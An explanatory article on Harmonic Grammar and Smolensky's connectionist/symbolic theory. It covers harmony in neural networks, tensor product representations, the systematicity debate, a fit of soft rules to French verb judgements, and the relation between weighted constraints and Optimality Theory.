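# Harmonic Grammar and the integrated connectionist/symbolic theory

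## Harmony and symbols in a neural network

Harmonic Grammar is a theory of well-formedness, the degree to which a word or sentence conforms to the grammar of a language. *The dog slept* is well-formed English and *dog the slept* is not, while many other sentences merely sound odd to speakers. In *Harmonic Grammar*, Legendre, Miyata and Smolensky (1990) proposed that a single number can account for such judgements. This number, called harmony, comes from the study of neural networks, where it describes how well the activity in a network fits the connections between its units. In a 1992 technical report, they made the proposal part of a general account of the mind, the integrated connectionist/symbolic theory. Many linguists know the work through its successor, Optimality Theory, which also selects the best structure but does not use numerical scores.

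A connectionist network consists of simple units, each with a number called its activity. Weighted connections link the units. A weight is positive if activity in one unit promotes activity in the other, and negative if it suppresses it. Each unit multiplies the activity arriving along each connection by that connection's weight, adds up the results and sets its own activity based on the total. No unit contains a rule, and any knowledge the network has is in its weights.

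In the 1980s such networks became popular as models of thinking. The established view, called classical by its defenders, compared the mind to a computer program that builds and rearranges strings of symbols by rule. Fodor and Pylyshyn defended this view against connectionism in their 1988 paper *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. Their best-known argument concerns systematicity: anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. A classical theory explains this easily, since both thoughts consist of the same three symbols in a different order. Aydede's *Language of Thought* describes the dilemma this poses for connectionists. If a network has no structured representations, it leaves systematicity unexplained. If it has them and its processes respond to their structure, it merely implements a classical machine, as a chip implements a program, and adds nothing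 to psychology.

Smolensky was looking for a position between the two. In his 1988 article, *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, he argued that hard rules describe a network's behaviour only at a higher level, while at a lower level many numerical constraints act at once, none of them absolute. To develop this idea, he needed a measure of how well a network satisfies its constraints and a way to represent a structured thought as a pattern of activity.

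### Harmony in a small network

Write the activities of all the units as a vector **a** and the weights as a matrix **W**, in which the entry wᵢⱼ is the weight of the connection between units i and j. Harmony is then

H(**a**) = **a**ᵀ**Wa** = Σᵢⱼ aᵢwᵢⱼaⱼ

Harmony is the sum, over every pair of units, of the product of their two activities and the weight between them. A positive connection between two active units raises harmony, and a negative one lowers it. In other work on networks, the same quantity with its sign reversed is called energy.

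Suppose a network has three units that can each be on (1) or off (0). The connection between units 1 and 2 has weight +2, the one between 1 and 3 has +1, and the one between 2 and 3 has −3. Harmony counts each connection twice, once in each direction, so H = 2(2a₁a₂ + a₁a₃ − 3a₂a₃). If unit 1 is the input and stays on, four states are possible. The state (1,1,0) has a harmony of 4, (1,0,1) has 2, and (1,0,0) and (1,1,1) both have 0. Harmony is highest with unit 2 on and unit 3 off, because the strong negative weight between them lowers harmony when both are on, and unit 2 has the stronger connection to unit 1.

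Activity spreads as the units update one at a time, each switching on if its total input is positive and off if it is negative. From (1,0,0), unit 2 receives 2 and switches on, which raises harmony from 0 to 4. Unit 3 then receives 1 − 3 = −2 and stays off, and nothing changes after that. Harmony never falls under this rule, because a change in one unit's activity changes harmony by twice that change times the unit's total input, and the change and the input never have opposite signs.

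The argument requires symmetric weights, no connection from a unit to itself, and units that update one at a time. Take two units with activities of 1 or −1 and a weight of −1 between them, and start both at 1. If they update simultaneously, they both flip to −1, then back to 1, and keep alternating while harmony stays at −2. If only one had flipped, harmony would have risen to 2.

Even if harmony rises steadily, the network may not reach the maximum. If unit 3 in the three-unit network updates first, it receives 1 and switches on. Unit 2 then receives 2 − 3 = −1 and stays off, and the network settles at (1,0,1), with a harmony of 2 instead of 4. Legendre and colleagues knew of this problem. They noted that every update raises harmony in a variety of network designs, and assumed, as an idealisation, that the network finds the maximum. Their central claim about language, which depends on that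 assumption, is that the harmony a network reaches in processing a sentence measures how well-formed the sentence is, and that speakers' judgements of acceptability rise with it.

### From a string to a pattern of activity

A sentence must be represented as a vector before harmony can apply to it. Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, illustrated the difficulty with NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce written English. NETtalk takes in seven letters at a time, and each of the seven positions has its own pool of units, with one unit per letter. This representation is local, meaning that each unit stands for one thing. The output is a speech sound, represented by a pattern over units for features such as *nasal* or *tensed*, and each of these units takes part in many different sounds. Connectionists value this distributed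 kind of representation as the source of much of their models' power. But NETtalk's letter positions are separate, like the numbered locations in an ordinary computer memory. Smolensky wanted to distribute the positions as well as the things that occupy them.

Simply adding patterns together will not do. Let the letters *a* and *b* be the patterns **a** = (1,1) and **b** = (1,−1) over the same two units. Their sum is (2,0), whichever letter comes first, so *ab* and *ba* come out the same. Smolensky's remedy was to describe a structure as a set of fillers in roles. In *ab* the filler *a* occupies the role of first position and *b* that of second position, and the roles get patterns of their own, here **r**₁ = (1,1) and **r**₂ = (1,−1). (The roles have their own units, so it does no harm that the numbers are the same as for the letters.) To bind a filler to a role, multiply every element of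 the filler by every element of the role. This operation is the tensor product, written ⊗. The whole string is the sum of its bindings:

- **a** ⊗ **r**₁ = (1, 1, 1, 1)
- **b** ⊗ **r**₂ = (1, −1, −1, 1)
- *ab* = (2, 0, 0, 2)

For *ba* the bindings are **b** ⊗ **r**₁ = (1,1,−1,−1) and **a** ⊗ **r**₂ = (1,−1,1,−1), which add up to (2,0,0,−2). The two strings now have different vectors, although both use the same four units.

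The encoding can also be reversed to recover the letters. Written as two rows, (2,0,0,2) becomes (2,0) and (0,2). Multiplying each row by **r**₁, element by element, and adding up within the row gives (2,2). This is halved, because **r**₁ multiplied by itself gives 2, and the result is (1,1), which is *a*, the letter in first position. The same steps with **r**₂ give *b*. Exact recovery of this sort is possible as long as the role patterns are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others.

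A network needs at least n units to represent n independent patterns. Embedding requires more, because a filler can itself be a tensor product, so that a phrase can sit inside a larger phrase, and each level multiplies the number of units again. With ten units for fillers and ten for roles, a constituent one level down takes 100 units and a constituent two levels down takes 1,000. In *Tensor Representations and Harmony Theory*, a thesis critical of the whole approach, Gourley (1995) lists the size of the networks among the approach's main problems. Some ambiguities remain however many units there are. The sum of *ax* and *by* contains the same bindings as the sum of *bx* and *ay*, so a network that stores the first two strings on top of each other is in the same state as one that stores the other two.

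### One system, two descriptions

The 1992 report, *Principles for an Integrated Connectionist/Symbolic Theory of Higher Cognition*, joined harmony and tensor products into one theory. Smolensky, in *Harmonic Grammars for Formal Languages*, a short conference paper that refers readers to the report for the full discussion, states the basic principles compactly, and in that version they come to this:

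| | Lower level: units and weights | Higher level: symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Representations | Patterns of activity, each spread over many units | Structures made up of fillers in roles |
| Processes | Activity spreading through all connections in parallel | Manipulation of entire structures at once, embedded parts included |
| Harmony | **a**ᵀ**Wa**, computed from activities and weights | A sum of numbers, one for each pair of constituents in the structure |

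Both columns describe the same system. The tensor product translates between the two descriptions of a representation. If the weights meet certain mathematical conditions, the spread of activity amounts to building the structure with the highest harmony that contains the given input. The sum over pairs of constituents later yields a grammar of soft rules.

The entry on processes is the least obvious, and the four-unit example helps. Suppose the task is to reverse a two-letter string. An ordinary program would copy out the first letter, move the second one forward and put the first one back behind it. The network only has to flip the sign of the second and fourth activities, which turns (2,0,0,2), or *ab*, into (2,0,0,−2), or *ba*. The same operation leaves *aa*, which is (2,0,2,0), unchanged, and it would reverse strings of any other letters too, because it swaps the two role patterns and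 does not touch the fillers. The network never extracts a letter. The 1992 report, as quoted by Gourley, describes a "kind of parallel holistic manipulation of symbolic structures". *Symbolic functions from neural computation* (Smolensky, 2012) gives a more general theorem that a single linear transformation of the activity vector computes, in one step, any function composed of the basic operations on binary trees (taking them apart, putting them together, exchanging symbols).

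The theory rejects the charge that its networks merely implement symbolic programs. *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture* (Guarini, 1996) uses a definition on which a lower level implements a higher one only if the higher level gives a complete and precise step-by-step account of how the system evolves. A Pascal program meets this definition because its text already determines what the machine code does. In a tensor product network, symbols correctly describe the input and output, but no sequence of symbolic operations leads from one to the other. Where the units respond non-linearly, only the description in terms of units is complete, even if the hardware never fails. Smolensky also had a practical reason to care about this. He thought a network that just ran a symbolic program might be faster and survive damage better, but would be as brittle as the program.

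Smolensky also objected to connectionists who wanted to do without symbols. Some of them argued that because children learn to represent sentences without instruction, a network with the right learning rule would too, so theorists did not need to work out the representations themselves. Smolensky replied that the learning rules of 1990 looked too weak to do this. Even if they succeeded, researchers would still have to explain how the trained network worked, and just observing networks, biological or artificial, had so far explained very little about them. He also thought language was too hard a problem to tackle without using what linguists already knew about its structure.

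Maximising harmony does not by itself produce symbols. The four units can also take the state (2,0,0,0), which lies halfway between *ab* and *ba* and encodes neither, and nothing in the formula for harmony keeps a network out of such blends. Gourley argued that the networks of the 1992 report have stable states that correspond to no valid parse tree (the branching diagram of a sentence's structure), and that they therefore cannot sort well-formed strings from ill-formed ones, although their designers had claimed they could. By 2012 Smolensky had a remedy, a second process that runs alongside the maximisation of harmony and draws the activity towards patterns that do encode a structure. The need for this process lends some support to Gourley's argument.

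### Are the constituents really there?

Philosophers had a different worry. Fodor and McLaughlin, in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, a paper of 1990 reprinted the following year, accepted that one can encode a sentence as a tensor product and denied that this explains anything about thought. Pieced together from the accounts that Aydede and others give of it, the argument goes like this:

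1. Systematicity holds as a matter of psychological law, so a theory must show which mental processes bring it about.
2. Those processes have to respond to the constituents of a thought, such as *John*, *loves* and *Mary*.
3. A constituent can cause something only if it is actually present.
4. Classical constituents are always present. In the definition that Aydede quotes, one expression is a classical constituent of another "only if the first is tokened whenever the second is tokened". To token an expression is to produce an instance of it, and nobody can write *John loves Mary* without writing *John*.
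5. The constituents of a tensor product representation need not be present. When the four units are in the state (2,0,0,2), the pattern (1,1,1,1), which stands for *a* in first position, occurs nowhere in the network.

It follows that these constituents cause nothing and that the network does not causally explain systematicity. On this view, the vector may represent a structure without having one.

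Fodor and McLaughlin added a second complaint, which Guarini quotes. One can wire a network so that it can represent *John loves Mary* if and only if it can represent *Mary loves John*, but one can just as well wire it so that it can represent *John loves Mary* if and only if it can represent some unrelated thought, or *The Last of the Mohicans*. They said that classical theory, unlike connectionism, rules out such minds.

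Smolensky's main reply came in 1995 and ran to sixty-seven pages. Because of its length, McLaughlin (1997) offered only a partial rejoinder in *Classical constituents in Smolensky's ICS architecture*. Tetzlaff (2006), in *Bee-ing There*, a dissertation that takes the classical side, reports two arguments from Smolensky's reply. The first is an analogy with a musical chord. The sound waves of the separate notes add up to a single complex wave, yet each note has effects of its own, since a listener can pick it out. The second is that tensor product constituents play "absolutely indispensable roles in the description and explanation of cognitive behavior". In the reversal of *ab*, for example, two numbers change sign, but explaining why this reverses the string, and why it would reverse any other, requires splitting the vector into fillers and roles.

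The argument from the chord is the weaker one. Tetzlaff points out that the waves of the single notes are physically present in the chord and pass through each other unchanged, whereas the vector (2,0,0,2) can arise in a network in which (1,1,1,1) has never occurred. Tetzlaff's objection to the other argument is that a mathematical decomposition is not a causal law, which is true but may not settle the matter. Replacing the first letter of *ab* with *b* changes the activities so that the reversed string ends in *b* instead of *a*. Changing the constituent therefore changes the outcome, and this is a good part of what people usually mean by a cause. Fodor and McLaughlin demand more: a separate physical instance of the constituent must produce the effect. Aydede notes that they treat this demand as obvious and hardly argue for it.

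Guarini fairly answers that the complaint about wiring holds for connectionist networks in general, a loose family with no defining features beyond parallel processing, but not for tensor product networks. Given patterns for Jack, Jill and loving, patterns for subject, verb and object, and the operations of multiplication and addition, a tensor product network that can represent Jack loving Jill can also represent Jill loving Jack. But this guarantee comes from the theorist's choice of design, not from connectionism as such. Aydede concludes that if these networks have combinatorial structure and processes that respond to it, they already are a language of thought, of a new and interesting kind, and whether the parts of a thought are stored side by side or superimposed is a detail of implementation. Smolensky would then be right about the mechanism but wrong to call it a rival to the classical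 theory.

In all of this work, a theorist designs the representations. In 2019, Tom McCoy, Tal Linzen, Ewan Dunbar and Smolensky tested whether networks develop similar representations through training alone, in *RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor Product Representations*. They trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to reproduce strings of digits, and then checked whether sums of filler–role products could approximate the networks' vectors. The fit was very close. For four models trained on natural sentences, however, a plain sum of word patterns without roles did nearly as well as any structured encoding. Training can evidently produce tensor product structure where the task depends on exact order, but these models of ordinary language had acquired little of it. They were also far smaller than the language models of 2026, so the result for natural sentences may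 not apply to newer models.

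## Soft rules and the test on French verbs

Violating condition X makes a sentence ill-formed under a hard rule, but under a soft rule it lowers the sentence's harmony by a fixed amount C, and speakers may still accept the sentence if its other properties compensate. In 1990 Legendre and colleagues derived soft rules from the mathematics of networks and, in a companion paper, tested them on a difficult problem in French syntax.

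### From connections to rules

The derivation starts from the formula for harmony, **a**ᵀ**Wa**, and replaces the activity vector **a** with a tensor product representation, the sum of a structure's constituent vectors. With two constituents, **c**₁ and **c**₂, multiplying out gives

H = (**c**₁ + **c**₂)ᵀ**W**(**c**₁ + **c**₂) = **c**₁ᵀ**Wc**₁ + **c**₂ᵀ**Wc**₂ + (**c**₁ᵀ**Wc**₂ + **c**₂ᵀ**Wc**₁)

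The first term depends only on **c**₁, the second only on **c**₂, and the bracket on both. Larger structures likewise have one term for each constituent and one for each pair.

Suppose the four-unit network that represents *ab* as (2,0,0,2) has only one connection, which joins units 1 and 4 with a weight of +1. The harmony of *ab*, calculated from the units, is 2 × (2 × 2) = 8. Calculating from the constituents gives the same total, because *a* in first position, (1,1,1,1), contributes 2, *b* in second position, (1,−1,−1,1), contributes 2, and the pair contributes 4. The pair's contribution is a soft rule: if a string has *a* in first position and *b* in second, add 4 to its harmony. This rule is the combined effect of the connections on two patterns and is not located in any single unit.

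Harmony cannot contain a term for three constituents because it is quadratic, meaning that each product in its formula contains just two activities. Each activity may be a sum of contributions from many constituents, but when the product is multiplied out, each term involves at most two of them. A rule about three constituents at once would need connections that join three units, which standard networks don't have.

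To calculate the harmony terms from the lower-level network with which a speaker processes French, one would have to know its weights and activity patterns. Legendre and colleagues instead took the form of the rules from the theory of networks, left the lower-level network largely unspecified, and estimated all the harmony terms from speakers' judgements. This assumes that the terms can vary independently, which is reasonable if the network has far more weights and activities than there are terms, since some setting of them will then probably produce any values that fit the data. If many constituents had to share a few units, some combinations of values would be impossible.

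### Melting ice and working students

French speakers accept *La glace est facile à faire fondre* ("Ice is easy to make melt") but reject *Les étudiants sont faciles à faire travailler* ("The students are easy to make work"). Both verbs are intransitive, so the traditional division of verbs into transitive and intransitive does not explain the difference. Linguists call this construction Object Raising. With a transitive verb such as *dire* ("tell"), the sentence can begin with the verb's direct object (the truth that someone tells) but not with its subject (the children who tell it). The ice therefore behaves like a direct object, while the students behave like a subject.

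Since the late 1970s many linguists have therefore divided intransitive verbs into two classes. The single argument of an unergative verb, such as *travailler* ("to work"), is a subject in the underlying structure, or a "deep" subject. The single argument of an unaccusative verb, such as *fondre* ("to melt"), is a deep direct object, which appears in subject position in a sentence like *The ice melts*.

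Many French verbs do not behave consistently as unaccusative or unergative. Legendre had identified ten constructions, or contexts, that separate the two classes, and found verbs that behave as unaccusative in six, four or only one of them. *Exister* ("exist") behaves that way in one context and *être* ("be") in two, although their meanings should make both typical unaccusatives. Marking each verb in the lexicon as unaccusative or unergative explains the behaviour of roughly half the verbs. Other linguists appealed to meaning: whether the argument is animate and acts voluntarily, whether the event has a natural end point (telicity), and whether the verb can describe an action in progress (progressivity). Legendre found that these features strongly influence the French judgements, but that none of the simple semantic rules proposed for other languages works for French.

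### Fitting the judgements

For the test, Legendre and colleagues chose the four contexts that identify the most unaccusative verbs. These were Object Raising, a construction with *croire* ("I believed Marie to have already gone out"), the participial absolute ("Gone before dawn, Pierre arrived…") and the reduced relative ("The melted snow formed mud"). They combined 143 verbs with different kinds of arguments to get 190 pairings, then put each pairing in all four contexts to get 760 sentence types. Several informants who agreed with one another, including Legendre, judged the sentences on a five-point scale from unacceptable to acceptable. The researchers coded the five points as 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, a choice they described as rather arbitrary.

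The model represents a sentence with four constituents: the argument, the verb, the context, and the argument's deep role as subject or direct object. The deep role is not visible in the sentence, so the network assigns whichever role gives the higher harmony. The function 1/(1 + e⁻ᴴ) converts the harmony H into an acceptability between 0 and 1, so a harmony of 0 gives an acceptability of 0.5.

Giving every possible pair of constituents its own weight would have made the exercise pointless, because the pairs of context and verb alone would have required 4 × 143 = 572 weights, with only 760 judgements to determine them. Legendre and colleagues therefore borrowed restrictions from linguistics. For instance, a context can favour telic verbs but not *fondre* in particular. A verb can favour a deep subject or a deep object, but it cannot make sentences better or worse regardless of the deep role.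 This left 175 weights, of which 143 give each verb's preference for one deep role or the other and 32 express general rules of grammar, such as Object Raising's preference for deep objects. The general rules include a penalty for each context, which a sentence must overcome to be acceptable.

Such rules allow a verb to switch class between contexts, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a verb's lexical entry adds 2 to harmony when its argument is a deep object. One context adds 3 more, another adds only 1, and both carry a penalty of 4. In the first context, harmony is 2 + 3 − 4 = 1, and the sentence is acceptable. In the second, it is 2 + 1 − 4 = −1, and the sentence is unacceptable, although the verb's lexical entry is the same. A verb can therefore be more or less unaccusative, which a two-way classification does not allow.

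To find the weights, the researchers used back-propagation, a standard algorithm that repeatedly adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the error. They counted a major error when the network's output and the informants' judgement fell on opposite sides of 0.5, and a minor error when the two differed by more than 0.1. The results varied a little with the settings of the algorithm:

| | Major errors | Minor errors |
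|---|---|---|
| Best network | 2 | 64 |
| Worst network | 9 | 120 |

Whenever one network made fewer major errors than another, its errors were a subset of the other's. Legendre and colleagues knew of no other formal account that covered the French data nearly as well.

### What the fit is worth

All 760 judgements served as training targets, so the two major errors measure how closely the soft rules fit the training sentences. No sentences were left to test the network's predictions. Most of the weights were also fitted to little data. The 190 pairings involve 143 verbs, so at least 96 verbs occur in only one pairing, and only four judgements bear directly on each of their weights.

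Even so, a single weight per verb cannot produce every pattern of judgements. It pushes the verb towards subject or object in all four contexts at once, and all the verbs share the other 32 weights. Four yes-or-no judgements allow sixteen patterns, and by varying a verb's weight the researchers could work out which of these the model permits for a verb and argument with given features. They mention that there might be four. The trained networks largely agreed on the permitted patterns, so a new verb with a forbidden pattern would count against the model, but the 1990 papers report no test of this kind.

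Legendre and colleagues also argued more generally that a good fit is stronger evidence when structures have more roles. The number of harmony terms grows roughly as the square of the number of fillers, while the number of possible structures grows as the number of fillers raised to the power of the number of roles. With ten fillers, there are on the order of 100 terms, but 1,000 structures with three roles and a million with six. The argument is sound, but it supports the French result only modestly, because the sentences had just four roles and restrictions from linguistics were what reduced the number of weights to 175.

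The weights are hard to interpret. In a typical acceptable sentence, eight positive contributions added up to 32.5 and seven negative ones to −31.0, leaving a total of 1.5, which corresponds to an acceptability of about 0.82. If the positive contributions had been 5 per cent weaker, the sentence would have been scored as slightly unacceptable. When large numbers nearly cancel, it is risky to read any one of them as a fact about French. The researchers hoped that analysing the network would yield new linguistic insights, but in 1990 that work was still under way.

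They also did not present the training as a model of how children learn French. The procedure needs unacceptable sentences, labelled as such, as well as acceptable ones. They called the procedure "a formal trick" for automating the grammarian's tedious job of finding the numbers. Apart from the choice between subject and object, the trained model is in effect a logistic regression, a statistical method that predicts a yes-or-no outcome from weighted features. Its success is good evidence that syntactic and semantic preferences combine by degrees in these sentences, but much weaker evidence that the brain computes them with a network of the kind the theory describes.

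### Whole languages from pairwise rules

The French rules cover four constructions, but a full grammar also has to handle phrases inside phrases. In 1992 Smolensky proved that rules limited to pairs of constituents can do this, because they can specify any context-free language. A context-free language is a set of strings generated by rules that each replace one symbol with a string of symbols, regardless of what is next to it.

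Take a grammar with three rules:

- A → B C
- A → D E
- F → B E

The string B E is well-formed under F but not under A. Yet in a tree with A above B and E, every pair of symbols is allowed. B can be the left child of A by the first rule, E can be the right child of A by the second, and B and E can be siblings by the third. The error can be detected only by checking all three symbols together.

Smolensky could have allowed rules about three constituents, at the cost of leaving standard networks behind. He rewrote the grammar instead. In the new version, A first turns into either A[1] or A[2]; A[1] can only become B C, and A[2] can only become D E. Likewise F becomes F[1], which can only become B E. Since each numbered symbol has just one possible pair of children, checking each parent with each child separately is now enough. The soft rules are:

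- −1 for each terminal symbol (one that appears in the finished string)
- −2 for each plain symbol, such as A
- −3 for each numbered symbol, such as A[1]
- +2 for each link between parent and child that the grammar allows
- +1 for a start symbol at the top of the tree

The penalty for a symbol equals the number of neighbours it should have in a tree. A[1], for example, has a penalty of 3 because it needs one parent and two children. Each legal link adds 1 point for the symbol at each end, and the bonus at the top makes up for the parent that a start symbol lacks. A complete legal tree therefore scores 0, and any other tree loses a point for every legal neighbour that is missing.

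For the string B E, Smolensky lets both A and F be start symbols and treats B and E as terminals. The two analyses then score as follows:

| | A, A[1], B E | F, F[1], B E |
|---|---|---|
| Symbols | −2 − 3 − 1 − 1 = −7 | −2 − 3 − 1 − 1 = −7 |
| Legal links | +4 | +6 |
| Start symbol at the top | +1 | +1 |
| Harmony | −2 | 0 |

Under A[1], the link to E is illegal, so E lacks a legal parent and A[1] lacks a legal right child, which accounts for the −2. The analysis under F[1] wins, and because it reaches 0, the string belongs to the language.

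The method extends to unrestricted grammars, whose rules can replace several symbols at once. These grammars can generate any language that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can generate. Each rule gets its own new symbol between its left and right sides. With n symbols on the left and m on the right, the new symbol carries a penalty of n + m, and each of its legal links again contributes +2. Soft rules are thus at least as expressive as rewriting rules. Requiring soft rules to be pairwise does not by itself exclude any of these languages, so this restriction cannot explain why human languages have some patterns and not others.

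### From scores to a working network

Smolensky's proof concerns the scores of trees, but a network can take on any pattern of activity, and most patterns encode no tree. Gourley based his criticism on this difference. He accepted the scoring of trees after one correction. The bonus for a start symbol at the top of a tree depends on position, but the networks in the 1992 report must treat a given parent-child pair the same way at every depth. If the grammar never uses the start symbol below the top, the bonus can be removed and the symbol's penalty reduced from 2 to 1.

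He then asked how such a network could accept or reject a string. Entering the words as the leaves of a tree requires specifying the path from each leaf to the top, which gives the network the shape of the tree it is supposed to find. The network also has no unit that signals whether the string is accepted. That depends on the harmony of the final state, which the network maximises but does not calculate.

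To prove his main result, that these networks settle into states that are not valid trees, Gourley used the eigenvalues of the weight matrix. An eigenvector is a pattern **e** that the weights merely rescale, so that **We** = λ**e**, and the number λ is its eigenvalue. If the network's activity is t times this pattern, its harmony is λt² times the squared length of **e**. There are three possibilities:

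- Some eigenvalue is positive. Harmony then rises above 0 along that pattern. No tree scores more than 0, so the network can climb past all the valid trees to a state that is not a tree.
- The largest eigenvalue is 0. A whole line of states then has the maximum harmony of 0, and every point on it would have to encode a valid tree. Gourley shows that no weights satisfy the equations this would require.
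- All eigenvalues are negative. Harmony then has a single peak, where every unit has an activity of 0, and that state encodes no tree.

The argument is convincing for networks of this design, but it does not affect the theorem about trees. Gourley concluded that a particular implementation had failed, and he still thought the basic idea more promising than many other connectionist proposals.

Hale and Smolensky avoid these problems in *A Parser for Harmonic Context-Free Grammars* with a different kind of network, which has one unit for each symbol at each place in the sentence. For example, one unit stands for a phrase of type A that covers the first two words. The units for the words stay fixed as input, and the units for all possible phrases start switched on. A unit switches off when it lacks the neighbours that the grammar requires. If the start symbol for the whole sentence is still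 on at the end, the remaining units make up the correct parses, and if it is off, the network has rejected the sentence. In their example, a network of 54 units processes the ambiguous string AAAB and ends in a state that contains both parses.

Hale and Smolensky prove that the method works for any context-free grammar up to a chosen sentence length. The network has a proper input and output, and it does not settle into meaningless blends. But it achieves this by giving up distributed representation. Each unit stands for one symbol in one place, so longer sentences need a larger network. In 2012, Smolensky still treated computing a language in a distributed network as a separate problem from specifying it. Alongside the process that draws activity towards valid structures, he added random noise that gradually decreases, so that a network can leave a local peak of harmony and find the highest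 one.

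## Strict domination: from weights to ranking

Harmonic Grammar soon "evolved into a non-numerical formalism called Optimality Theory", as Smolensky noted in the conference paper on formal languages. He developed the new theory with Alan Prince, a specialist in phonology (the study of the sound systems of languages) who had co-written a critique of connectionist models of language. The two first presented it in Arizona in April 1991, and Prince and Smolensky (1993) set it out in full in a book-length manuscript, *Optimality Theory*. American phonologists adopted it very quickly. *On the rapid expansion of optimality theory* attributes this partly to the pair's skill in promoting the theory, at a time when the internet was growing rapidly and some phonologists felt that their field was stagnating.

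Much of Harmonic Grammar survived the change. Constraints still conflict, ordinary words and sentences violate many of them, and the grammatical form is the one that satisfies them best overall. In *Optimality*, a 1997 article, Prince and Smolensky illustrate this with the English sentence *It rains*. One constraint requires every sentence to have a subject, and another forbids words that contribute no meaning, such as *it* here. English ranks the first constraint higher, while Italian ranks the second higher, so Italians just say *piove* ("rains"). The theory's boldest hypothesis is that all languages have the same constraints and differ only in how they rank them.

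Prince and Smolensky replaced the numerical strengths of constraints with a ranking. They also dropped degrees of acceptability, even though the French experiment was designed to measure them. In Optimality Theory as first proposed, a form is either the best one available or ungrammatical.

### Russian devoicing, by ranking and by weights

The Russian word for "eye" ends in an s sound, *glas*, but in the genitive, *glaza*, the same consonant is a z. Linguists assume that speakers store the word with a z, as /glaz/, and that the grammar turns the z into an s at the end of a word. Pater (2009), in *Weighted Constraints in Generative Linguistics*, uses this pattern to compare the two theories. The consonants involved are obstruents, which come in voiced and voiceless pairs: the vocal cords vibrate for b, d, g and z, but not for p, t, k and s. Two constraints conflict:

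- Coda-Voice forbids voiced obstruents in a coda, the part of a syllable after the vowel.
- Ident-Voice requires every consonant to keep the voicing it has in the stored form.

Pater's test word is the invented /bad/, which has a voiced obstruent at each end. The grammar compares four candidates, or possible outputs: *bad*, *pad*, *bat* and *pat*. In Russian, Coda-Voice ranks above Ident-Voice. Coda-Voice eliminates *bad* and *pad*, because both end in a voiced d. Of the two that remain, *bat* changes one consonant and *pat* changes two, so Ident-Voice eliminates *pat*, and *bat* wins. English has the opposite ranking, so Ident-Voice eliminates everything except *bad*.

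The later form of Harmonic Grammar reaches the same result by arithmetic. A candidate scores −1 for each violation, and its harmony is H = Σ s·w, the sum over all constraints of its score multiplied by the constraint's weight. With a weight of 2 for Coda-Voice and 1 for Ident-Voice, the candidates come out like this:

| Output for /bad/ | Coda-Voice (weight 2) | Ident-Voice (weight 1) | Harmony |
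|---|---|---|---|
| *bad* | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| *pad* | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| *bat* | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| *pat* | 0 | −2 | −2 |

The winner is again *bat*, whose harmony is closest to zero. The exact weights do not matter as long as Coda-Voice has the larger one. Swapping the weights gives *bad* a harmony of −1 and *bat* −2, so *bad* wins, as in English. Some languages have no voiced obstruents. In both theories, a third constraint, against voiced obstruents in any position, allows *pat* to win.

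The weights must not be negative. *Pad* has the same violation as *bat* and one more, so it loses under either ranking and under any positive weights. This fits the evidence, since no known language devoices obstruents only at the beginning of syllables. With weights of −2 and −1, however, every sign in the last column flips, and *pad* wins with a harmony of 3. A negative weight turns a penalty into a reward, and a constraint that can penalize a structure in one language and reward it in another rules out very little. The 1990 theory had no such restriction, since its soft rules could raise or lower harmony.

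### When weights can imitate a ranking

Under strict domination, no number of violations of lower-ranked constraints can outweigh one violation of a higher-ranked constraint. A candidate that loses on a high constraint has, as Prince and Smolensky put it, "absolutely no hope of redeeming itself" lower down. Alphabetical order works the same way, with *azzz* coming before *baaa* because only the first differing letter counts.

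Weights can reproduce this if the number of violations is limited. Suppose there are three constraints and no candidate violates any of them more than once. Weights of 4, 2 and 1 then give exactly the same results as a ranking, because 4 is more than 2 + 1, and 2 is more than 1. If candidates can violate each constraint up to ten times, the weights must be further apart, such as 121, 11 and 1. With ten constraints, the top weight in this series is 11⁹, or about 2.4 billion. Prince and Smolensky wrote that, for practical purposes, their theory is "a very specialized kind of Harmonic Grammar" whose weights grow exponentially.

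If the number of violations has no limit, no fixed weights can always reproduce the ranking. Prince (2007) gives a minimal example, in which candidate *a* violates only the lower constraint, twice, and candidate *b* violates only the higher one, once. Ranking picks *a*, but weights w₁ and w₂ pick it only if w₁ > 2w₂. If *a* had n violations, the condition would be w₁ > nw₂, and however large w₁ is, some n breaks it. Prince also shows how to turn any set of violations into numerical values that do respect the ranking, though not by summing them with fixed weights. For two constraints, one could calculate v₁ + v₂/(v₂ + 1), where v₁ and v₂ are the numbers of violations of the higher and lower constraint, and the lowest total wins. The fraction always stays below 1, so no number of violations of the lower constraint can outweigh one violation of the higher.

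Real data are always finite, though, and for any finite set of words whose pronunciations follow from a ranking, some set of weights gives the same pronunciations. Weights can therefore describe whatever linguists have described by ranking, so the case for ranking has to be based on the other patterns that weights can describe.

### The argument from impossible languages

Prince and Smolensky imagine a critic who fears that optimisation requires numbers, and that numbers lead to "a system of complicated trade-offs" that can describe anything and explain nothing. They call this concern well-founded but reply that their theory needs only order, not quantity. Their argument is that a theory of grammar should exclude impossible languages, whereas numerical weights allow endless trade-offs between constraints that real languages do not show.

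Most generative linguists assume that a theory should exclude impossible languages. Many languages stress the first syllable of every word and many stress the last, but no known language stresses the syllable nearest the middle, although that rule is mathematically simple. A good theory of stress should explain this gap. Smolensky's proof about formal languages had shown that soft rules alone explain very few such gaps, so the limits have to come from the constraints and how they interact. Pater accepts this standard but admits that people in other fields might not. Allowing languages that nobody speaks is not an obvious flaw in a theory of how one person learns a language, and a pattern may be missing because it is hard to learn, not because grammar excludes it.

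Weights allow trade-offs, but not without limit. Prince and Smolensky illustrate strict domination with the constraints NoCoda, which forbids codas, and Parse, which forbids deleting sounds. If NoCoda ranks higher, the invented word /batak/ becomes *bata*, and if Parse ranks higher, it stays *batak*. A language deletes all the codas in a word or none, however many there are.

Weights predict the same thing, as Pater points out, because each coda removed costs exactly one deletion. Let c be the weight of NoCoda and p the weight of Parse. If a word has n possible codas and the speaker deletes k of them, its harmony is

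H = −c(n − k) − pk = −cn + (c − p)k

If c is larger than p, every deletion raises harmony, so all the codas are deleted. If p is larger, every deletion lowers harmony, so they all stay. No weights make it best to delete only some of them, so a language that permits one coda per word but not two is as impossible with weights as it is with ranking.

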